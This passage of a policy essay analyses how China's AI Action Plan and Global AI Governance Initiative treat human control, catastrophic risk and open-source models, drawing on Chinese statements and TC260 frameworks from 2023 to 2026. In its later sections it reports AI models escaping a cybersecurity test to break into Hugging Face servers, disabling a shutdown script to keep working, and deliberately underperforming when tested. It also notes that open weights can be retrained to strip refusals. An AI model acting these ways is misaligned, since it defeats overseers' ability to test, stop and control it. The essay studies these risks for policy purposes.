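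The Action Plan also doesn't say who must carry out its measures. The Initiative made developers responsible for human control, but the plan's usual subject is "we", and the Chinese text of point 10 has no subject. Point 9 comes closest to giving a named party a duty, because it calls for public bodies to assess their own AI regularly. That would cover a diagnostic system in a public hospital, but not a private company training a much more powerful model. According to a summary on the CADE Project's website, the AI ethics plan released at the 2026 conference calls for clarifying the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy AI, which suggests that officials saw the gap too.

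Some of this vagueness is normal in diplomacy, because thirty governments can endorse "tiered management" more easily than a list of forbidden capabilities. Concordia AI read the plan as a strong signal of support for joint testing and emergency protocols. Such a signal could help officials who want to negotiate the details, though they would still have to work out what those details should be.

### Open-source AI

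Both texts also promote open-source AI, which makes several of these safety measures harder to apply. The Initiative's fourth proposal calls for making AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms" and attaches no safety condition. Under the third, countries should keep AI out of the hands of terrorists.

The conflict arises because companies have little control over open models after releasing them. A company that offers a model only through its own website can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and ban users. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy and retrain it to remove its refusals. The company can't see what they ask or take the copy back. The Action Plan's traceability measure applies to "AI services", so it probably wouldn't cover private copies. An emergency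 response would also be difficult, because nobody could recall every copy.

China's TC260 has observed that open models have made AI much easier to deploy, and has warned that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*).

There are good reasons to support open models anyway. Outside researchers can examine them, which helps with the interpretability work that point 10 calls for. Poorer countries can adapt them to local languages and keep using them if a foreign supplier withdraws. Yao gives the example of a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. China also has its own interest in supporting open models. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described the popularity of Chinese open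 models as a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She also noted that the risks of release grow as the models become more powerful.

The Action Plan handles the conflict better than the Initiative does. Besides the safety guidelines for open-source communities, point 5 proposes "secure, reliable open-source platforms" and a compliance system. It also limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources (非敏感技术资源). That would be a significant restriction if "sensitive" covered models that could help someone build a biological weapon. But the plan doesn't define the term, and a government could just as well use it to protect trade secrets or military technology.

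*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release powerful open models, proposes making openness depend on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk". A developer could publish a model's weights once tests had shown that the danger was acceptable, and would otherwise withhold them or give more limited access. The Action Plan already has most of the parts of such a system, with testing and risk tiers in point 10 and open-source guidelines in point 5, but it does not connect them by requiring that a bad test result stop a release.

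## Do the omissions show a lack of concern?

Chinese officials may have left out extreme risks because they don't worry about them much, because they had covered them elsewhere, or because they wanted a text that dozens of other governments could accept. Chinese statements and technical documents from 2023 to 2026 help distinguish between these explanations.

### Three readings of the gap

The most generous reading is that China shares the concern and puts the details in other documents. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, gathers evidence for this. MIRI is an American nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. Its evidence includes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, and Xi's agreement with Joe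 Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The memo quotes the Initiative and the Action Plan only on governance tools, institutions and frameworks. It leaves out the Initiative's clause on human control, which would have supported its case better.

A collection of encouraging statements can't show how much they matter relative to everything else Chinese officials say. In the memo, every mention of extinction or existential risk comes from a scholar, such as Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Xi spoke plainly about loss of control, but the other officials tend to use metaphors such as wild horses, rhinos and Pandora's box.

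A less generous reading is that China ranks extreme risk well below development. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, called the safety of the most advanced AI "a secondary priority to AI development and economic growth". They found that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese months after its launch in February 2025. They also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, though they said compliance was patchy elsewhere too. Wu, who saw deployment as the Action Plan's main theme, didn't discuss extreme risk.

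But China could treat AI risk as secondary to development and still include a clause on human control, since adding one requires no spending. The Initiative does so in two pages that also promote development. A low priority therefore explains why China would spend little on the problem better than it explains why the Action Plan omits the phrase.

It is also possible that "control" means something other than what AI safety researchers mean by it. Sheehan and Singer (2025) wrote in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the party fears AI "could escape human—and therefore the party's—control". They described control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati wrote that a July 2026 essay in the party's top theory journal, taken at face value, suggests the party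 is leaning towards a wider idea of control that includes preserving human judgment. A doctor who approves whatever a diagnostic model recommends has lost control in this sense, even if the model would stop when told to.

These meanings overlap, though. If nobody can stop an AI system, the party can't either, so a party preoccupied with its own power has a strong reason to worry about that. Neither Arcesati nor Sheehan and Singer argued that Chinese officials care only about political control.

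### From the Security Council to the Action Plan

Three months before the Initiative, China's ambassador to the UN spoke in some detail about losing control of AI. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) told the Security Council on 18 July that countries should regulate AI according to two principles, "people-oriented" and "AI for good", to stop it "turning into a runaway wild horse". This is much clearer support for reading loss of control into the two phrases than anything in the Initiative. He also said countries must ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". He called abuse of AI by terrorists or extremists a significant threat to international peace.

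Zeng Yi briefed the same meeting, and MIRI quotes his warning that there would be a risk of AI causing human extinction in both the short and the long term. Zhang thanked him for the briefing. In October, Zhang himself sent the Initiative to the UN. It did not include the stop button he had asked for in July.

On 1 November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* counted 28 signatories, including the United States and the European Union. They agreed that the most advanced AI had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, quotes a passage on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system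 might not do what people want. The post notes that the declaration does not mention an AI takeover or human extinction.

China's signature on the declaration is weaker evidence than a text China wrote itself, because a government may accept a host's wording to stay in the talks. But it does show that China was willing to endorse the word "catastrophic" in diplomacy. Several developing countries that China hopes to win over, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also endorsed the declaration, according to a UK government press release.

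TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024, opens by stating that its purpose is to implement the Initiative. It warns that AI could make it much easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and tracing what people use AI systems for.

The framework also describes a risk that AI will acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". TC260 listed this under ethical risks, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. The closest countermeasure in that part is a call for emergency controls on AI systems in important sectors, such as government departments. Such controls might help if a hospital's system failed, but probably not if an AI system had already copied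 itself to servers in several countries.

Before the Action Plan, other Chinese institutions were already using even stronger language that its drafters could have drawn on. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA's founding document, from February 2025, proposes thresholds that would trigger a warning when an AI system might create "catastrophic or existential risks". Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reported that an official from China's economic planning agency publicly confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA at WAIC that July. CnAISDA also ran a three-hour session on safety at the conference.

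Premier Li Qiang also called for human control of AI when he opened the conference on 26 July 2025, the day the plan appeared. Concordia AI, whose staff attended, reported that his full remarks, which were not published, covered some topics in more depth than the official summary. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) led with Li's call for rules that have "broad consensus".

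### After the Action Plan

TC260 released the second version of its framework on 15 September 2025, seven weeks after the plan. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* called the first version a declaration and the second an operational manual. The new version warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The phrase means that dangerous information reaches the wrong people, not that people lose control of an AI system.

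The second version also covers the loss of human control over AI. Sheehan and Singer quote an appendix that requires that "humans retain the final decision-making authority", and a proposal for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations, which is roughly the stop button Zhang asked for in 2023. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the internet regulator's website that the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and the "long-term survival of humanity" (China Daily, 2025). But the framework lists nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer thought it unclear how the party ranks them.

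On 17 July 2026 Xi himself told WAIC that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Arcesati called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, after a January warning about future technologies in general. She thought he probably meant AI systems going wrong, but found it unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about systems whose goals differ from those of their makers.

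Xi also made promises in the speech, all about development. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places, build AI application centers with six regional and international groupings, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. He made no comparable promise on loss of control, such as to fund research or set up a shared emergency contact point.

A week later, the website of Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published a commentary that discusses loss of control at length, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (Zhong Yan, 2026). It describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find material about the test. The commentary explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paper clips, and cites Geoffrey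 Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humans will completely lose control. It also cites Yann LeCun, who considers such fears exaggerated, but reports a growing view that the risk is real (真实存在). None of this is about censorship, but the incident was convenient for a party outlet, and the commentary blames America's market-led approach for it.

The third version of the framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), is the most explicit of the series. Its preface says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace (自我递归提升) and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The framework also calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risks (灾难性风险), and its principle on preventing loss of control repeats the Initiative's clause on human control word for word.

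A boxed passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. TC260 concluded that such behavior challenges the controllability (可控性) and interruptibility (可中断性) of AI. Here, 可控 clearly refers to whether people can stop a machine.

Yet the sentence that mentions catastrophic risks also makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). The first version contained much the same statement. Coverage for the Chinese public was less alarming than the document. State broadcaster CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quoted experts on contaminated training data, compliance tests and regulatory sandboxes, and didn't mention loss of control.

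Qiushi itself went further in November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (脱离人类约束). Qing added that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival (威胁人类生存). According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from the same month, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The editors kept the passage in a shorter version on Qiushi's website eleven days later, so they evidently didn't regard it as a slip.

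The essay's practical advice is much more cautious. It recommends that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust from there, because broad agreement is out of reach for now. Its author could therefore believe that AI might threaten human survival and still recommend that diplomacy begin with other subjects.

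### Explaining the omissions

Neither omission can be due to ignorance. A Chinese ambassador had asked the UN Security Council for a stop button for AI before the Initiative came out, and a Chinese committee had described AI seizing control from humans before the Action Plan did.

Beijing may have been less worried in 2023 than it sounded in 2026. In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued that Chinese decision makers had treated the safety of the most general models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and became more proactive as the models approached the frontier. The Initiative's drafters may have known the vocabulary but thought the danger remote. Lu also noted that China's leaders now have more to gain from showing that they share foreign audiences' concerns, so the stronger language may partly be marketing.

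The dates weaken the idea that China left the details to other documents. TC260 published its first framework eleven months after the Initiative, so the Initiative's drafters couldn't have relied on it. They could have hoped that something like it would follow, and TC260 presented it as implementing the Initiative. The Action Plan's drafters had the first framework available, but Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the third version, connects the series only to the Initiative and doesn't mention the Action Plan.

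Differences in audience explain part of the gap. Sheehan and Singer judged the second framework to be mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because it came out at a domestic cybersecurity event. At the UN meetings the following week, China instead promoted a plan for spreading AI through the economy. An official from a poorer country who wants affordable computing power may have little interest in shutdown scripts. However, Zhang and Xi both raised loss of control in front of foreigners, so a foreign audience didn't rule the subject out.

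The need for wide agreement explains the omission of catastrophic risk better than it explains the omission of human control. If foreign governments helped to negotiate the Action Plan, some may have feared that other countries would use talk of catastrophe as an excuse to deny them technology. Governments seem much less likely to object to saying that people should control AI. The Bletchley signatories accepted the word "catastrophic", but they were a small group at a summit about safety, while the Action Plan was meant to appeal to many more countries.

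Priorities probably explain the Action Plan's omissions best. The plan deals mainly with access and deployment, and its drafters could easily have treated human control as a settled principle that didn't need repeating. This fits the rest of the record, in which Chinese officials describe the danger in increasingly strong terms but their specific promises are about development.

A preoccupation with party control is the weakest explanation for the omission, because a party that cared most about control would have had good reason to keep the clause. It better explains which rules came first. In January 2025, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement its first framework. The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer reported that October dealt with labeling AI-generated content rather than shutting down a model that resists.
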